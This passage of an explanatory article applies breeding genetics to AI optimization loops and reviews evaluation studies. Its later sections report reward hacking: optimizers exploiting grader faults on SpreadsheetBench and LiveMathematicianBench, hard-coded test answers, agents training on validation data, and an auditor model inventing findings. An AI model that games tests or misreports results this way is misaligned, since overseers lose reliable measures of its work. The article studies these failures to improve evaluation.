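Despite these risks, switching to a reused test can greatly improve a loop. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent from Meta that enters the machine-learning competitions in MLE-bench. The team set out to explain a problem that Toledo and colleagues had reported in 2025 with an earlier agent, AIRA-dojo. When that agent searched for longer, its validation scores kept improving, but its results on the hidden test data eventually got worse. Choosing each final program by its test score instead of its validation score would have raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points.

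Toledo and colleagues attributed this to the search overfitting the validation data. But some of the difference in medals would appear even without overfitting, because the best test score among the programs is partly due to chance.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues suspected inconsistent scoring instead. In the earlier setup, agents split the data themselves, wrote their own scoring code and reported their own results, so a program could win because its validation data happened to be easy. In the most extreme cases of lock-in, a bug gave a program a perfect score regardless of the data, and no later program could beat it.

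Their protocol takes scoring away from the agents:

1. Before the search, the system randomly divides the labeled data into 80% for training, 10% for guiding the search and 10% for the final choice. Every candidate in every run gets the same division.
2. The agents see the training data but not the labels in the other two parts.
3. A separate program scores each candidate on the search data and returns only the score.
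4. When the search ends, the system picks the candidate that does best on the data reserved for the final choice.

The team ran the agent three times on each of 30 competitions and measured its percentile rank, which is roughly the share of human competitors it would have beaten. They reported that the protocol added 13.0 points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72, though their results table implies 15.0 and 19.7. Between 24 and 72 hours, the average rank rose from 71.8 to 76.0 with the protocol but did not improve without it (56.8 to 56.3).

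Hambardzumyan and colleagues also checked whether the agents were overfitting to the search data. When the final program was chosen by its search score, test results kept improving as the search went on, whereas overfitting should have made them worse. Choosing on the reserved data was only marginally better. They conclude that the earlier decline came from noisy, inconsistent evaluation and not from memorizing the data, but add that overfitting could still appear when agents have more computing time.

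The second check is good evidence that reuse did little harm in these runs. The cause of the earlier decline is less certain, because the comparison without the protocol gave agents back control of the data split, the labels and the scoring code all at once. Easy validation data or faulty scoring code may have caused most of the decline.

### Fair rankings and honest scores

These findings are compatible because they concern different quantities. Hambardzumyan and colleagues measured how well the final programs performed on separate test data, while inflation is how far a loop's own score exceeds true performance. A shared test can improve the choice of candidate and still exaggerate how good that candidate is.

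In the running example, suppose half of the noise variance comes from the difficulty of the questions. Giving every candidate the same test then raises the true gain from 0.8 to 1.1 points when selecting the best of 100 candidates. The winner's measured lead is still 4.8 points too high, compared with 7.1 when every candidate answers different questions.

| What the loop scores | Comparison between candidates | Winner's score |
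|---|---|---|
| Each candidate on its own questions | Easy questions can decide it | Much too high |
| All candidates on the same questions in every round | Difficulty cancels | Too high, and more so over time |
| All candidates and the incumbent on new questions each round | Difficulty cancels, but the incumbent loses its protection | Too high, but luck doesn't carry over |
| Only the final winner, on unused questions | None | Right on average |

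The amount of data also matters. A tenth of a competition's labeled data is usually far more than 16 questions, so the agents' scores in *AIRA2* probably accumulated much less luck than the scores in the prompt-writing loops.

A loop can therefore rank candidates on one fixed set and report the result on a held-out set, as long as nobody uses the held-out scores for selection. If a team runs ten loops and publishes the one with the best held-out score, it has used the held-out set for selection too. Meta's team also selects on the reserved data in its protocol, so it reports results on test data that played no part in the choice.

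### Limiting what a test reveals

Human researchers have reused public benchmarks for years. Theory suggests that this could cause severe overfitting, because a researcher who has seen many scores could tailor a model to the quirks of the test. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, review evidence that this has happened less than expected. Recht and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two heavily used image benchmarks. Accuracy was lower on the new images, but improvements on the old tests largely carried over. Roelofs and colleagues (2019) found little sign of substantial overfitting in more than 100 machine-learning competitions.

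Revealing less about each result can make an evaluation safer to reuse. In 2015 Blum and Hardt proposed the *Ladder* for competition leaderboards. It updates a competitor's best score only when a new submission beats it, and it shows only rounded scores. Bertran and colleagues go further and return a single bit indicating whether the agent's new model beat its best so far.

This makes it possible to bound the overfitting. For a model fixed in advance, the probability that accuracy on n validation items differs from true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2 × exp(−2nε²), by Hoeffding's inequality. An adaptive agent doesn't fix its models in advance, but here it learns about the validation data only through the bits. Given the training data and the agent's random choices, each possible string of bits leads to one particular model, so the bound has to cover only a finite list of models.

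The length of that list depends on where the improvements can fall. The first submission always counts as one. If the agent makes up to T submissions, the other j − 1 improvements up to the j-th can fall among the remaining T − 1 submissions in

N = (T − 1) choose (j − 1)

ways. Requiring the bound to hold for all N models at once gives a margin of error of

ε = √(ln(2N ÷ δ) ÷ (2n))

where δ is the accepted chance of failure at that improvement. Bertran and colleagues allow 50 submissions and seven improvements, and divide a total failure chance of 5% equally among the seven. With 5,000 validation items, the margin is 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. By then there are about 14 million possible models, but the margin has only doubled, because it depends on the logarithm of their number.

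The number of items matters much more. The same formula gives a margin of 21 points at the seventh improvement with 256 items and 83 points with 16, so one-bit feedback can't make a tiny test trustworthy. The guarantee also requires fixing the limits on submissions and improvements beforehand, and it fails if the language model saw the validation data during its training.

### Why research agents overfit so little

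Bertran and colleagues tested this on eight tasks, from predicting incomes to training language models, with Claude as the research agent. On held-out data, agents that received one bit of feedback per submission matched or slightly outperformed agents that saw full scores. Coarse feedback therefore seems to be enough, because the agents mostly chose between approaches with large effects. On the five classification tasks, a tighter version of the bound gave margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points, and validation and held-out accuracy actually differed by 0.0 to 1.9 points.

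They suggest that agents overfit so little because successful strategies are short to describe. A good recipe usually consists of a few familiar choices, such as an architecture, an optimizer and a batch size. A description that short can contain little information about particular validation items.

To test this, they had a model summarize each improved strategy in at most 32 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). A fresh agent received the summary and the training data, but not the validation data or the first agent's code. The fresh agent's models came within 5% of the original result, or beat it, for 38 of 41 strategies. With an empty summary, it only matched the first agent's first attempt, so the summaries did carry the necessary information. In one language-modeling case, a strategy with about 30 unusual settings still worked when summarized in 16 tokens. Performance dropped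 sharply at eight tokens, when the summary no longer mentioned the batch size.

This is good evidence that the strategies were simple, but simplicity may not be needed to explain the small gaps. The smallest validation set in these experiments had 5,000 items, which gives a 90% accurate model's score a standard error of 0.4 points. Even if an agent submitted 50 equally good models with independent errors, the best score would overstate that model's accuracy by only about 1 point. The prompt-writing loops used far fewer questions, and their scores were inflated even though the instructions were short.

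Small gaps also depended on hiding the validation data from the agents. In another experiment, Bertran and colleagues gave the agents full access to that data and told them to maximize validation performance by any means. For several tasks, they also made cheating more rewarding by shrinking the validation set or adding wrong labels. The agents often trained directly on validation examples. For 38 of 102 improvements, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result.

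Fresh agents given summaries of up to 128 tokens and no validation data could not reproduce those gains. They fell more than 5% short of the claimed validation result in all 38 cases. They also fell short in 6 of the other 64 cases, so the test raised some false alarms. The experiment deliberately made overfitting easy and severe, and a gain inflated by only a few percent could pass the same check.

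## Finding out whether better parents give better offspring

A good ranking is enough to make one round of selection worthwhile. For gains to build up over many rounds, edits of a better candidate must also tend to beat edits of a worse one. Experiments have given mixed results on how far this holds in AI loops.

### The parent-offspring regression

Breeders measure inheritance by plotting offspring's records against their parents' and fitting a line. In the dairy herd described earlier, heritability is 0.3 and a cow passes on half of her genetic advantage, so the slope is 0.15. A cow that gives 1,000 kg more milk than average has daughters that give about 150 kg more, if the bulls are average.

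For an AI loop, the same slope is

slope = h² × b

where b is the share of a parent's true advantage that its edited versions keep on average. For the cow, b is 0.5. If an edit adds or subtracts the same amount whatever it is applied to, b is 1. If the language model ignores the parent and writes something new, b is 0.

Suppose the loop in the running example always picks the best of 100 candidates and makes the next 100 by editing it. The table shows how much the pool's average true value rises if the spread of true values stays at 1 point and edits of an average candidate are, on average, as good as that candidate.

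| Share of the advantage kept (b) | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | After many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points | 0 points | 0 points |
| 0.5 | 0.4 points | 0.8 points | 0.8 points |
| 0.9 | 0.7 points | 4.6 points | 7.1 points |
| 1 | 0.8 points | 7.9 points | No limit |

With b at 0.5, editing soon loses as much in each round as selection gains, and further rounds add nothing.

### Estimating inheritance from a loop's logs

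Most loops record each candidate's parent, so it is easy to regress children's scores on their parents' scores. But the resulting slope can be far too low or far too high. Noise in the parents' scores lowers it, so in the running example even perfect inheritance gives a slope of only 0.1. Scoring parents and children on the same questions raises it, because a child that copies most of its parent's text also repeats many of its lucky answers. The logs also cover few parents, nearly all of them winners, and later rounds may differ from earlier ones for reasons other than parent quality.

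A separate experiment avoids most of this. Researchers can draw 20 candidates at random, including some that the loop rejected, and have the language model write ten edits of each under identical instructions. They can then score the parents and the children on different questions, fit a line predicting the children's scores from their parents' scores, and divide its slope by the heritability of the parents' scores.

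Testing whether better parents give better offspring takes many evaluations when scores are noisy. Suppose b is 1 in the running example, edits of one parent have a true spread of 1 point, and each edit gets one score. If each parent also gets one score, the estimate of b has a standard error of about 1, which is too large for the estimate to be useful. With 30 scores per parent, which takes 800 evaluations, the standard error falls to about 0.3. The estimate can then distinguish full inheritance from none, but not from half.

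### Judging a parent by its offspring

Even when a parent's performance is measured perfectly, it can be a poor predictor of how its descendants will perform, because an edit can break the combination of settings that made the parent good. Plant breeders have the same difficulty. Cobb and colleagues distinguish a line's own performance from its breeding value, which is its value as a parent, and say that public plant-breeding programs make too little use of breeding values when choosing parents.

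*Progeny testing*, such as judging a bull by his daughters, estimates breeding value from the offspring's average performance. With n daughters by unrelated cows, its accuracy is

√(n × h² ÷ (4 + (n − 1) × h²))

With a heritability of 0.3, records from five daughters predict a bull's breeding value with an accuracy of 0.54, about the same as a cow's own record gives for her. Fifty daughters raise the accuracy to 0.90. Cattle breeders have to wait years for the daughters to produce milk, while an AI loop waits only for a round of edits, which are also new candidates.

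Whether progeny testing is worthwhile depends on how well a parent's own true value predicts its children's average. Suppose that average varies between parents with a standard deviation of 1 point, as true values do in the running example. Scoring ten children once each estimates a parent's average with an accuracy of 0.71. Scoring the parent ten times gives 0.73 if its true value predicts the children's average perfectly, so scoring the children has no advantage. If the correlation between the two is 0.5, scoring the parent ten times gives only 0.36.

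### The Huxley-Gödel Machine

Some coding agents improve themselves by rewriting their own code. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes one that tests each new version on a coding benchmark and adds it to an archive of possible parents. The paper's rationale is that rewriting an agent is itself a coding task, so a better benchmark score also indicates that an agent is better at improving itself.

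Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, dispute this and use a form of progeny testing instead. They judge an agent by its *clade*, which is the agent and all its descendants. Their estimate is the number of tests the clade's members have passed, divided by the number they have taken. The system usually edits agents from clades with high pass rates, but sometimes tries one it has little data on.

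To compare the two approaches, Wang and colleagues used finished runs to check how well each system's measure predicted the best score among an agent's descendants. They left the branch containing that best descendant out of the clade estimate, so that its own score would not help predict it. SICA is another self-improving coding agent that relies on benchmark scores. The weighted correlations give more weight to predictions based on more tests.

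| System and measure | 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, weighted | Unweighted | Polyglot coding tasks, weighted | Unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA, agent's own score | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, agent's own score | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine, clade's pass rate | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

The clade's pass rate predicted descendants' results better than an agent's own score did in every column, though on SWE-bench the unweighted advantage was small. Part of the advantage may come from having more data. An agent's own score is based on few tests, so it would correlate weakly with its descendants' results even if inheritance were perfect. Each system also produced its own family tree, so the correlations come from different agents. A comparison with equal numbers of tests on the same tree would show how much the choice of measure matters.

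The final results slightly favor the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which uses the clade method. All three systems started from an agent that solved 40% of the 60 SWE-bench tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7%, the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3% and SICA 50.0%. The top two differ by only two tasks, a gap that noise could easily produce. In a longer run on all 500 tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised the success rate from 53.2% to 61.4%. The resulting agent also solved 40.1% of tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used, compared with 34.8% for its ancestor. That is good evidence of real improvement, but the longer run did not include a rival method.

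A more direct test gives an old and a new improver the same starting point and compares what they produce. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* describes several such tests. In one, an agent found by automated search and one designed by people each improved the same starting agent in three runs. The resulting agents scored 0.780 and 0.782, which the experimenters called inconclusive. In another, an improver that had rewritten itself did better than the original when it used GPT-4, but not GPT-3.5 or Mixtral.

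### Editing parents or starting afresh

The simplest check on inheritance is to compare edits of selected parents with an equal number of independent proposals. In *Dictionaries, Not Darwin*, Li (2026) made this comparison for equation discovery, where a language model has to find the formula behind a set of measurements. Each of 25 problems had three runs, with 100 calls to a DeepSeek model allowed per run. A run counted as solving its problem if its formula had almost no error on data outside the range used to fit it.

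| How the run found formulas | Median relative error on new data | Solved runs, out of 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent proposals | 0.049 | 16 |
| Edits of selected parents | 0.045 | 16 |
| Model told to combine several parents | 0.200 | 11 |
| Independent proposals, with a program recombining their terms | 0.000000005 | 50 |

Editing the parents gave no detectable benefit. The quality of the first proposals largely determined the outcome. In 96% of random pairs of one successful and one unsuccessful run, the successful run had better first proposals. Useful terms in a formula survived only weakly from one generation to the next.

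The last row shows a different kind of inheritance. A conventional program took the terms from all 100 proposals, added some standard mathematical ones, and searched for the combination of up to six that best fitted the data. The right terms were often scattered across several proposals. The search solved 35 runs with the standard terms alone, so the language model contributed less than the table suggests. Repeating the process for four more generations kept the number of solved runs at about 50, though the crudest way of repeating it reduced this to 38.

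Hambardzumyan and colleagues got a different result with their research agent on machine-learning competitions. They compared the full system with a version that produced independent solutions on eight GPUs and selected the best one. The table shows the average percentile rank against human competitors, with standard errors of about 3.5 points.

| Version | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
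| Evolution, eight GPUs | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Independent solutions, eight GPUs | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| Evolution, one GPU | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |

Independent sampling almost stopped improving after the first day and ended at about the same level as evolution on a single GPU. Some slowdown is expected, because going from 100 independent candidates to 300 raises the selection intensity by only 15%.

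The experiment doesn't show that choosing better parents caused the difference, because the independent agents also had no shared memory and forgot their own earlier attempts. A version in which agents edited randomly chosen earlier programs would separate the benefit of selection from the benefit of building on earlier work.

Several differences between the tasks could explain the conflict:

- **How much work a parent passes on.** A language model can write a whole formula in one attempt. A competition program takes hours of exploring data and fixing bugs, and a fresh start throws that work away.
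- **How well scores identify good parents.** Many formulas fit the same measurements. In one of Li's problems, combinations of terms with nearly equal scores had errors on new data that ranged over about five powers of ten. Selecting parents on such scores would help little even if inheritance were strong. The competition agents had a more consistent evaluation.
- **How hard the problem is.** If independent proposals often succeed, there is little left for later rounds to add.

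Li's second experiment gives some support to the last explanation. The task was to write rules for packing items into bins. On easy instances, no form of evolution clearly beat independent proposals. On harder ones, independent proposals used 3.91% more bins than the ideal number. Recombining programs from a stored population reduced the excess to 3.36% and did better in seven of nine comparisons, with two ties. Editing parents without such a population reduced it to 3.57%, a difference within the margin of error. With only nine comparisons, this is weak evidence about which kind of inheritance works best.

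*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) bears on how carefully a loop needs to choose its parents. It compared six research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks, using the same language model and code editor for all of them. Karpathy's *autoresearch*, which always edits the current best program, improved results by an average of 0.192 of each metric's range. The AI Scientist v2, which searches a tree of programs in four stages, averaged 0.193. Both agents build on earlier programs, so comparing them cannot show whether editing beats starting afresh.

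The greedy agent tended to do better on tasks where small edits often helped, while broader searches tended to do better where most edits failed. Zou and colleagues then built an agent that searches greedily until it gets stuck and then explores several branches. It beat all six earlier agents, but they designed it after analyzing those agents' results, so it still needs a test on new tasks.

### Why progress slows even with perfect scores

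Selection raises the average by discarding variants, which leaves less variation for the next round. Breeders track the loss with the *effective population size*, Nₑ, the size of an idealized, randomly mating population that would lose variation at the same rate. Without new mutations, such a population loses a fraction 1 ÷ (2Nₑ) of its genetic variance each generation. A herd of 50 cows that all mate with one bull has an Nₑ of about 4, so it loses 13% of its variance per generation, or half in about five generations.

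Cobb and colleagues advise plant breeders to monitor this number and to limit how much any one parent contributes. They add that breeding can keep making progress for decades from a fairly small effective population, and that mutation slowly restores variation.

For an AI loop, a rough equivalent is the effective number of parents, 1 ÷ (p₁² + p₂² + …), where each p is one parent's share of the new candidates. A greedy loop has one effective parent. Hambardzumyan and colleagues choose parents at random, giving higher-ranked programs a greater chance. With 50 programs stored, their formula picks the top program 11% of the time and gives about 15 effective parents. Related programs make the real diversity lower than that.

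A loop with one parent stores no variation and depends entirely on new edits. Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Organon*, warn that quick early gains often confine a search to a narrow family of solutions, after which progress stalls. Their agent can revise its own search procedure, for example by measuring how much each lineage is still improving and moving effort to neglected ones. But diversity alone may not help. Zou and colleagues found no significant association between the variety of an agent's programs and its final result. Early improvement and focused exploration far from the starting program were associated with better results.

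Close relatives also share errors. If all the children of one parent inherit a quirk that happens to suit the test questions, they all score too high, and averaging their scores doesn't reveal it. Suppose half of the noise variance in the running example is shared within a family. The average of ten children then has a noise standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 0.9 if their errors were independent. Progeny tests are therefore less accurate than the same number of independent evaluations would be, unless fresh questions expose the shared quirk.

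Good changes also become rarer as the incumbent improves. Suppose the scores are perfect and the quality of proposals follows a bell curve. If the average proposal is one standard deviation below the incumbent, about one in six is an improvement. If it is two standard deviations below, about one in 44 is, and at three, about one in 740.

Hu and Tang observed a steep fall of this kind in most of their prompt-writing loops. After the first round, 61% to 96% of rewrites failed to improve on the incumbent, depending on the model and task. When the Qwen3.5-4B model rewrote its own one-sentence instruction, every first rewrite helped, but only 7% of later rewrites helped on TREC and 20% on Banking77. The first round produced 90% to 112% of the final gain, so the remaining 19 rounds added almost nothing or slightly reduced the gain. With the older Qwen2.5 models on TREC, the first round produced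 only 38% to 54%, so later rounds roughly doubled the gain. As improvements become rarer, a noisy loop also needs a higher acceptance threshold.

Breeders call the point where a trait stops responding to selection a *selection limit*. It can occur while genetic variation remains, for example when the genes that increase a trait also reduce fertility. Crossing separate lines sometimes restarts progress. Bult and Lynch (2000) crossed two lines of mice that had stopped responding to selection for larger nests, and further selection increased nest size again. The counterpart in AI would be to combine the results of independent runs.

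Better proposals can also help. When a 14-billion-parameter model wrote the instructions for Hu and Tang's 1.5-billion-parameter model, the gain on TREC rose from 14–24 points to 26–33. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026) adds a model that learns to predict whether a change to a coding agent will help. In the median run, the share of new agents that passed a preliminary test rose from 5% to 45%. The average success rate on that test rose from 17% to 29.5%, but letting the original system revise each draft once raised it almost as much, to 29.25%. Using both raised it to 36.5%.

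Someone whose loop has stalled can look for the cause by generating equal numbers of edits of the incumbent, edits of older or rejected candidates, and independent proposals, then scoring them all on fresh questions. If edits of other candidates do as well as edits of the incumbent, the search should widen. If independent proposals also match edits of the incumbent, the loop is gaining little from inheritance. If almost no candidate beats the incumbent, the loop probably needs a better source of proposals, or there may be little left to gain on the task.

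## Telling real gains from exploited evaluations

A stalled loop shows that something is wrong, but a loop can also report large gains that survive re-evaluation and carry over from a parent to its edited versions, yet are worthless because the candidates exploit a fault in the test. Raising the score this way, without doing the task better, is usually called *reward hacking*. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes such behavior as routine in current systems. Its examples include writing the expected answers to test cases directly into a program, training on the test set and playing down problems.

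### Why an exploit looks heritable

Gains that come from luck disappear when a loop evaluates the same candidate again, as the recorded gains did in the Terminal-Bench runs described earlier. Gains from an exploit would have remained after that retest, because the test would still have had the same flaw. Repeated scoring is also the standard way to measure heritability, so heritability estimates include score differences caused by exploits as real differences between candidates.

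Suppose one in ten candidates in the running example contains a shortcut that adds 30 points to its score and nothing to its true value. The shortcut adds 0.1 × 0.9 × 30² = 81 to the variance of the scores, raising it from 10 to 91. The heritability estimated from repeated scoring would rise from 0.10 to 82 ÷ 91 = 0.90, so the test would seem excellent. But only about 1% of the variance (1 ÷ 91) would come from differences in true value.

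The top scorer among 100 candidates would now score about 32 points above the pool's average, but its true value would be only about 0.5 points above average. Without the shortcut, the top scorer's true value would have been 0.8 points above average. The gain in true value shrinks because only the ten or so candidates with the shortcut can get the top score.

### Why noisy tests favor shortcuts

The next table shows how often a given candidate out of 100 wins if a change adds a fixed number of points to its score. The middle column uses the running example's noise. The last column uses scores averaged over 100 runs, which cuts the noise to 0.3 points.

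| Points added to the score | Chance of winning, noise of 3 points | Chance of winning, noise of 0.3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 2% | 8% |
| 5 | 20% | 98% |
| 10 | 73% | over 99.9% |
| 30 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

These chances are the same whether the added points are real or not. But real improvements to a system that already works often add only a point or two, while a shortcut can raise the score on most of a test's items, so noise hides the small improvement more easily than the shortcut. Reducing the noise helps real improvements get selected when no shortcut is available, but it doesn't prevent a shortcut that adds many points from being selected.

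Zeng and colleagues found that SkillOpt-Lite exploited the grader of SpreadsheetBench, which tests agents on editing spreadsheets. The released grader reads cells without recalculating them, so it treats every formula as an empty cell. Writing the computed number instead of a formula raises the score by about 30 points, and all eight runs of SkillOpt-Lite with one small model produced this tactic.

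The team then repaired the grader by having it recalculate the formulas with LibreOffice, a free office program. Writing numbers instead of formulas still raised scores by about 6 points, because LibreOffice can't evaluate some functions. That gain equals two or three of the 39 validation tasks, about as much as scores vary between runs. Only 2 of the 12 artifacts evolved with the repaired grader still led to numbers being written instead of formulas, though half of the 12 contained the rule in their text.

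### An audit of large gains

Reported gains from prompt and skill optimizers sometimes reach 10 to 40 points, far more than noise could produce. Zeng and colleagues audited the largest of these gains on 12 benchmarks with three language models. For each benchmark, a language model searched the optimized prompts and skills for instructions that might explain the gain. The researchers checked these instructions by hand, rewrote the most likely one as a single rule, and added it to the original prompt. The rule was usually one sentence, and they didn't revise it after seeing its results.

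The added rule recovered a median of 90% of the gain in the 27 model-benchmark combinations that gained more than 3 points. The team also repaired the eight benchmarks they had found faulty, either by restoring the official grading or by accepting any answer with the right meaning. When they rescored the same prompts and skills on the repaired benchmarks, the median gain fell from 17.6 to 0.8 points. The next table shows results for GPT-5.6 Luna on six of these benchmarks.

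| Benchmark | Fault in the released test | Gain on the released test | Gain from the added rule | Gain on the repaired test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | Accepts only a bare whole number | 39.5 points | 57.8 points | 2.5 points |
| SpreadsheetBench | Treats formulas as empty cells | 38.4 points | 39.9 points | 5.9 points |
| LiveMathematicianBench | One answer option is right whenever it appears | 36.8 points | 9.7 points | −1.2 points |
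| OfficeQA (questions about documents) | Omits the official instruction to give a bare value | 21.1 points | 21.4 points | −0.1 points |
| DocVQA (questions about scanned pages) | Requires nearly exact wording | 14.1 points | 15.5 points | −0.7 points |
| HotpotQA (questions that need several articles) | Rejects right answers in other words | 6.7 points | 12.6 points | 5.5 points |

On AIME, the model scored 11.5% with its original prompt, mainly because the grader couldn't parse its answers. On the repaired test, the same prompt scored 80.3%. Whether the formatting instruction counts as an exploit depends on the goal. The instruction is a real improvement for someone whose software accepts only a bare number, but it doesn't make the model better at mathematics.

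The fault in LiveMathematicianBench is harder to excuse. In 85 of the 177 released questions, one option states that another option is correct but a stronger result can be proved. That option is always the correct answer, so a model can get all 85 right without reading the mathematics. The added rule recovered at most half of the gain here because the models often did not follow it. The optimized skill gave a reason for the rule and repeated the rule just before the final answer, so the loop had also found wording that the models would follow.

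Some large gains were legitimate. Two methods that rewrite an agent's code raised scores on ALFWorld, the household simulation, by 16 to 32 points with two of the models. The original agent kept only the last two steps of its history, and one run that changed only this setting gained 29 points. On HotpotQA, most of the gain that remained after the repair came from finding more of the relevant articles. A noisy loop can find only large gains, whether legitimate or exploited, so a large gain isn't proof of an exploit.

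The audit shows that one rule can reproduce most of these gains, but someone still had to find that rule, and the researchers wrote theirs after reading what the loops had produced. The repairs may also be imperfect. Grading by meaning relied on two language models that were also among those tested. When the team reran prompt and skill optimizers on the repaired SpreadsheetBench, the largest gain was 5.8 points. It came from one method that adapted to a small fault in the repaired test by avoiding functions that LibreOffice can't evaluate.

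### The Price equation

The breeder's equation predicts how selection changes the trait that breeders select on. The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, describes how any trait changes, including ones that nobody measured or wanted to change. In an AI loop that selects prompts, the trait could be a prompt's length or whether it contains a particular shortcut.

Let z be a candidate's trait value. Let w be its reproductive success, meaning the number of copies or edits it leaves in the next pool divided by the average number, so that w averages 1. If its offspring differ from it by d on average, the next pool's average trait value is the average of w × (z + d). The change is therefore

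change = average of w(z + d) − average of z

= (average of wz − average of z) + average of wd

Because w averages 1, the part in parentheses is the covariance of w and z, which gives

change = Cov(w, z) + average of wd

The covariance is the *selection* term, and the rest is the *transmission* term. When the trait is the score itself, the selection term is the breeders' selection differential S. *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026) also equates the selection term with S in a study of how social institutions spread.

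Suppose four of ten prompts contain a shortcut. The loop keeps two prompts, both with the shortcut, and makes five edits of each. The two kept prompts each have a w of 5 and the other eight have 0, so the average of wz is 1. The selection term is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. If one edit in ten deletes the shortcut, the transmission term is −0.1. The two terms sum to 0.5, so the share of prompts with the shortcut rises from 40% to 90%.

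The equation also shows how luck differs from an exploit. If the loop in the running example copies the best of 100 candidates and scores the copies again, the selection term for the score is 7.9 points and the transmission term is −7.1 points, because the copies don't inherit the winner's luck. If the lead came from an exploit, the copies would keep it and the transmission term would be about zero. A real improvement would also give a transmission term of about zero, so distinguishing it from an exploit requires some measure of the real goal.

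### Traits that spread during training

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) applies the Price equation to *reinforcement learning*, in which a model gives several answers to a prompt, a grader scores them, and an update makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The population is all possible prompt-answer pairs, and w is an answer's probability after the update divided by its probability before. If a trait z is visible in the answer, such as its length, an update can't change its value for a given answer. The transmission term is then zero, and the trait's average changes by Cov(w, z).

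A trait that tends to occur in well-rewarded answers therefore spreads even if the grader ignores it. Soubki and colleagues call this *trait hitchhiking*. They first demonstrated it with a simple simulated policy that chose among 16 actions for each of 512 prompts. The reward depended only on an action's hidden quality. Traits more common among good actions spread, while those more common among bad actions became rarer.

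They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Some runs had no suggested answers. In the others, each question came with a suggested answer from "another person", which was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. After training, they gave the model 512 questions with wrong suggestions and checked whether changing the suggestion changed the answer.

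Models trained without suggestions, or with suggestions that were right at most 25% of the time, ended up ignoring them. At 50%, one of three runs came to follow almost every wrong suggestion, and at 75% and at 90%, two of three did. The Price equation's estimate of the change, averaged over the runs, was within 0.016 of the measured change in every condition.

Whether this trait was really hitchhiking is debatable. The example question has four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Until the model learns the arithmetic, it earns extra reward by following suggestions that are right more often than that, which may be why the habit appeared only at 50% and above. This makes the suggestions more like the shortcut in SpreadsheetBench than an irrelevant trait that accompanies good answers.

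A second experiment followed 15 internal features of a 2-billion-parameter model as it trained on grade-school mathematics. Generally, features that were initially more active in correct answers became more active, and those initially more active in wrong answers became less active. Most of the change happened in the first three to five of 20 updates. The correlation between the estimated and measured changes was 0.98.

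This agreement mainly confirms that a sample of answers is enough to estimate both sides of an equation that is true by definition. The equation includes the model's probabilities after an update, so it explains a past change but doesn't predict the next one. Soubki and colleagues also had to freeze the second model's early layers to keep the meaning of its features fixed, which they say may be impractical in ordinary training.

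The equation is easier to apply to a loop that selects prompts or programs, because the logs record which candidates left offspring. A researcher can track a few traits that shouldn't matter, such as length or the number of formatting instructions, and calculate their covariance with w. If selection keeps spreading one of these traits, the test may be flawed.

### Side effects in livestock

Breeders see the same effect when they select animals for output. If the genetic correlation between milk yield and fertility in the dairy herd is −0.3, the top 5% of cows by milk yield will have an average genetic merit for fertility 2.06 × 0.55 × 0.3 = 0.34 standard deviations below the herd's. This happens even if nobody selects for low fertility. Rauw and colleagues reviewed such side effects in 1998, including leg and heart problems in fast-growing chickens and poorer fertility and health in high-yielding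 cows.

Soubki and colleagues give the example of the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev, who began breeding silver foxes for tameness in 1959. Within a few generations, some foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails. Later researchers have disputed how much selecting for tameness caused these changes, because the foxes came from fur farms where some of the traits already existed.

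Laying hens provide a closer parallel to reward hacking. When hens share a cage, a hen can lay more eggs than the others by bullying them. Her egg count is accurate, repeatable and probably heritable, but breeding from the hens with the highest counts can make the flock less productive. In the 1990s the geneticist William Muir selected whole groups of related hens by their combined performance, and deaths in shared cages fell steeply within a few generations. The Price equation can describe this by splitting its selection term into a covariance between groups and an average covariance within groups, which can have opposite signs.

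Breeders usually control side effects by adding fertility and health to the score they select on. Soubki and colleagues similarly suggest that reinforcement learning subtract a penalty for each unwanted trait from the reward. Both methods require someone to notice the trait and measure it.

### Training models to please the grader

A selection loop can only keep a shortcut that some candidate already contains, whereas reinforcement learning can strengthen one that the model initially takes only rarely. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with deliberate loopholes, including one in which the model grades itself. Models often learned to use the loopholes without being told to.

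Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, encountered the problem while training Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden bad behavior. They first rewarded it for a judge's rating of how concerning its findings were, then for its results on models in which they had planted a bad behavior. Under these rewards, it learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it hadn't established.

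Two changes to the auditor's training helped. The judge compared two investigations of the same model instead of scoring each separately, and half of the training cases had no planted behavior. If every model in a test has a planted behavior, an auditor can do well by always reporting one. LiveMathematicianBench had a similar flaw, since one answer option was always right. The retrained auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and rarely reported a planted behavior where there was none.

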